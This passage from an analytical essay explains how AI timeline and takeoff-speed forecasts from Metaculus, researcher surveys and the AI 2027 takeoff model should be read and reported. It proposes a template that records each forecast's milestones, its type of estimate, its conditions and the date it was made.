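| November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | 42 months |
| October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | 33 months |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 28 months |

The November 2024 figures come from an earlier copy of the question by casens. In two years the date moved by only a month, while the gap shrank by 14 months, so someone who followed only the date would have missed the change. The steady date is partly a coincidence, though. In June 2026 the Metaculus medians were June 2028 for weak AGI and February 2033 for general AI. Over the next four months they moved earlier by almost ten months and more than two years, respectively.

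Metaculus has forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff speed, but they don't show how one depends on the other. It has asked a similar question about how the existential risk from AGI depends on when AGI arrives. Users gave a 40% risk if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, and 29% if it arrives in the 2030s. Asking for the median takeoff length if AGI arrives in each of those periods would show how takeoff forecasts vary with timelines.

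### Questions about economic growth

Christiano's test is the subject of Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), where users gave a 57% chance that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. The question is scheduled to resolve in January 2050. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked only whether any such four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and the answer was 43%.

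These numbers conflict if both questions concern the years before 2050. A gradual takeoff in Christiano's sense requires a four-year doubling, so it can't be more likely than a four-year doubling. A sudden takeoff would normally include a four-year doubling too, because output that doubles in one year has usually at least doubled over the four years containing it. The 43% is therefore roughly the chance of any takeoff, gradual or sudden.

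The most likely explanation is that many users read the 57% question as "If output ever doubles that fast, which doubling will come first?" On that reading, the chance of a gradual takeoff before 2050 is 0.57 × 0.43, or about 25%, the chance of a sudden one is about 18%, and the chance of neither is 57%. Some users may instead have ignored the 2050 date. Either way, someone who quotes "57% for a slow takeoff" could be reporting more than twice the probability these users give it. Splitting the question into "Will there be a takeoff by 2050?" and "If there is, will it be gradual?" would remove the ambiguity.

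Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* handles its milestones better. It asks how many years will pass between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any previous year, and it allows negative answers. The median was about four years, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 1.9 years before AGI to 14.8 years after it. The forecast therefore gives at least a 25% chance that explosive growth comes before AGI, which most takeoff questions rule out. The exact numbers aren't very informative with only 63 forecasters, but the wording is a good model for other questions.

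### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known early survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, asked about the two quantities separately. AI researchers were first asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and they could answer "never". The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom then asked the researchers to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within a given time after that. The median estimate was 10% for within two years and 75% for within 30 years.

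This covers the first two of the three questions, although "between two and 30 years" is a very wide range for a typical takeoff. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask whether the length of takeoff would depend on when machines reached this level. Respondents who expected that in 2025 and those who expected it in 2090 each gave a single number for what would follow.

AI Impacts' surveys used a harder start milestone, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point, and a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive in that time. Explosive progress is an effect on the world rather than a capability, and it can be the more likely end milestone because it may not require vastly superhuman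 AI. AI that merely matched people at every task could already be numerous enough to speed up technology.

Survey respondents also rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. This question has the advantage of not asking when AI will do the research, but respondents judge an argument instead of estimating how long the acceleration would take. A researcher who expects it to take eight years and one who expects no acceleration should both reject the argument.

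The dates in these surveys depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while the median for every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap between them is far longer than most of the takeoffs in this debate, so subtracting the date in one survey from the date in another is a very bad way to estimate takeoff length.

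Narrower milestones cause fewer arguments because people can check whether AI has won a competition without agreeing on what AGI means. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists forecasts for particular tasks, including 2051 for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and 2066 for proving theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals. These milestones are useful for testing whether forecasters' dates tend to be too early or too late, but winning a competition doesn't mark the start of a takeoff.

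### What the AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumed

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the estimates of takeoff length behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its median estimate is about a year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. It states at the start that the forecast is conditional on the coder arriving in March 2027 and on the computing power for training not growing afterwards.

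The March 2027 condition matters because part of their reasoning depends on it. They thought that most obstacles that could keep AI from doing research as well as the best scientists in 2027 would also keep it from coding as well as the best programmers. If AI is a superhuman coder by then, those obstacles probably aren't there. This reasoning wouldn't apply in the same way to a coder that arrived in 2035, because whatever held AI back for those eight extra years might also slow down what came next. So their estimate of one year answers question 3 for that early date, and someone who expects the coder in 2035 shouldn't simply add a year.

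The condition about computing power has the opposite effect. Companies would almost certainly keep adding chips, so takeoff should be somewhat faster than the forecast if everything else in it is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland left out the added chips because they wanted to know whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

Their forecast is also a real case in which medians don't add up. It has three steps, with a "superintelligent AI researcher", vastly better than any human researcher, between the superhuman researcher and full superintelligence:

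| Step | Time for humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI during the step | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | about 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | about 2 months |

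The first time comes from their simulation. The other two come from the same kind of calculation as for the first step, with a speed-up that rises exponentially. Before rounding, the three add up to about nine months, which gives December 2027, the date superintelligence arrives in the scenario. But the median in their simulations was April 2028, four months later.

The difference comes from the uncertainty in each step, which can take far longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. Their 80% interval for how long humans alone would need for the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years. A story in which every step takes its median time therefore finishes earlier than the median of the whole forecast. Their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, so "about a year" was the middle of a range from three months to more than seven decades.

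Kokotajlo and Lifland also reported that four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had a median of 0.55 years for the first step, nearly twice their own 0.3. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, and linked to the newer model that replaced it. Even so, the original forecast comes closer than any of the surveys to meeting the standard of the three questions, because readers can see exactly where it starts and ends and what it assumes.

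### A reporting template

Anyone who reports a forecast should include at least the start and end milestones, whether each figure is a median or a most likely value, the conditions the forecaster assumed, and the date she made the forecast. If the press coverage of January 2026 had included all four, its mistakes would have been hard to make.

People can confuse a median with a most likely value even when no journalist is involved. Lifland told AXRP that the timing of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication his median had moved later, but the team kept 2027 because they still thought it was one of the most likely years.

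Forecasters themselves can be unclear about the conditions their forecasts assume. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. Its dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 on that assumption, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2030, should give an unconditional chance of 40%. Either number is fine to report, as long as readers are told which one it is.

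Scott Alexander's list of AI forecasts on Astral Codex Ten is a good model. He forecasts the arrival of AGI separately from the diffusion gap (how long AI then takes to spread through knowledge work), and he gives more than a median for each. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, and the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than three years. He omits a 75% figure for the gap rather than inventing one, and explains that by then he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

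Filling in the template also shows what a forecast leaves out. These are the headline figures that Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start milestone | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Arrival date | Likely in 2027 |
| End milestone | AI that can automate all white-collar work |
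| Date of the end milestone | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Length of takeoff | No separate figure in the headline forecast |
| Median or most likely value | Neither: the figures are probabilities for a fixed date |
| Conditions | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Date of the forecast | 10 November 2026 |

The missing length is hard to reconstruct from the other entries. Suppose a forecaster gave the AI researcher an 80% chance of arriving before 2028 and the white-collar milestone a 50% chance. If the researcher arrives first, and does so before 2028, the chance that the other milestone follows by the same deadline is 50/80, or 63%. But the time left for that would range from almost a year, if the researcher arrived in January 2027, to a few weeks, if it arrived in December. The deadline would also favour short takeoffs, since they are more likely to finish before it.

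The template makes real disagreements easier to see. Zvi uses the same start milestone and year but puts the chance somewhat below 50%, so the disagreement is about the future and not about definitions. It is also fairly small, since he would be surprised to see nothing close to such an AI by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

The conditions matter especially here because Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If companies paused and no AI researcher arrived in 2027, that wouldn't show the forecast was wrong. The post's title, which says it looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all, omits the condition. A headline could include it in about the same space, for example "AI could take over AI research in 2027 unless companies slow down, forecasters say".
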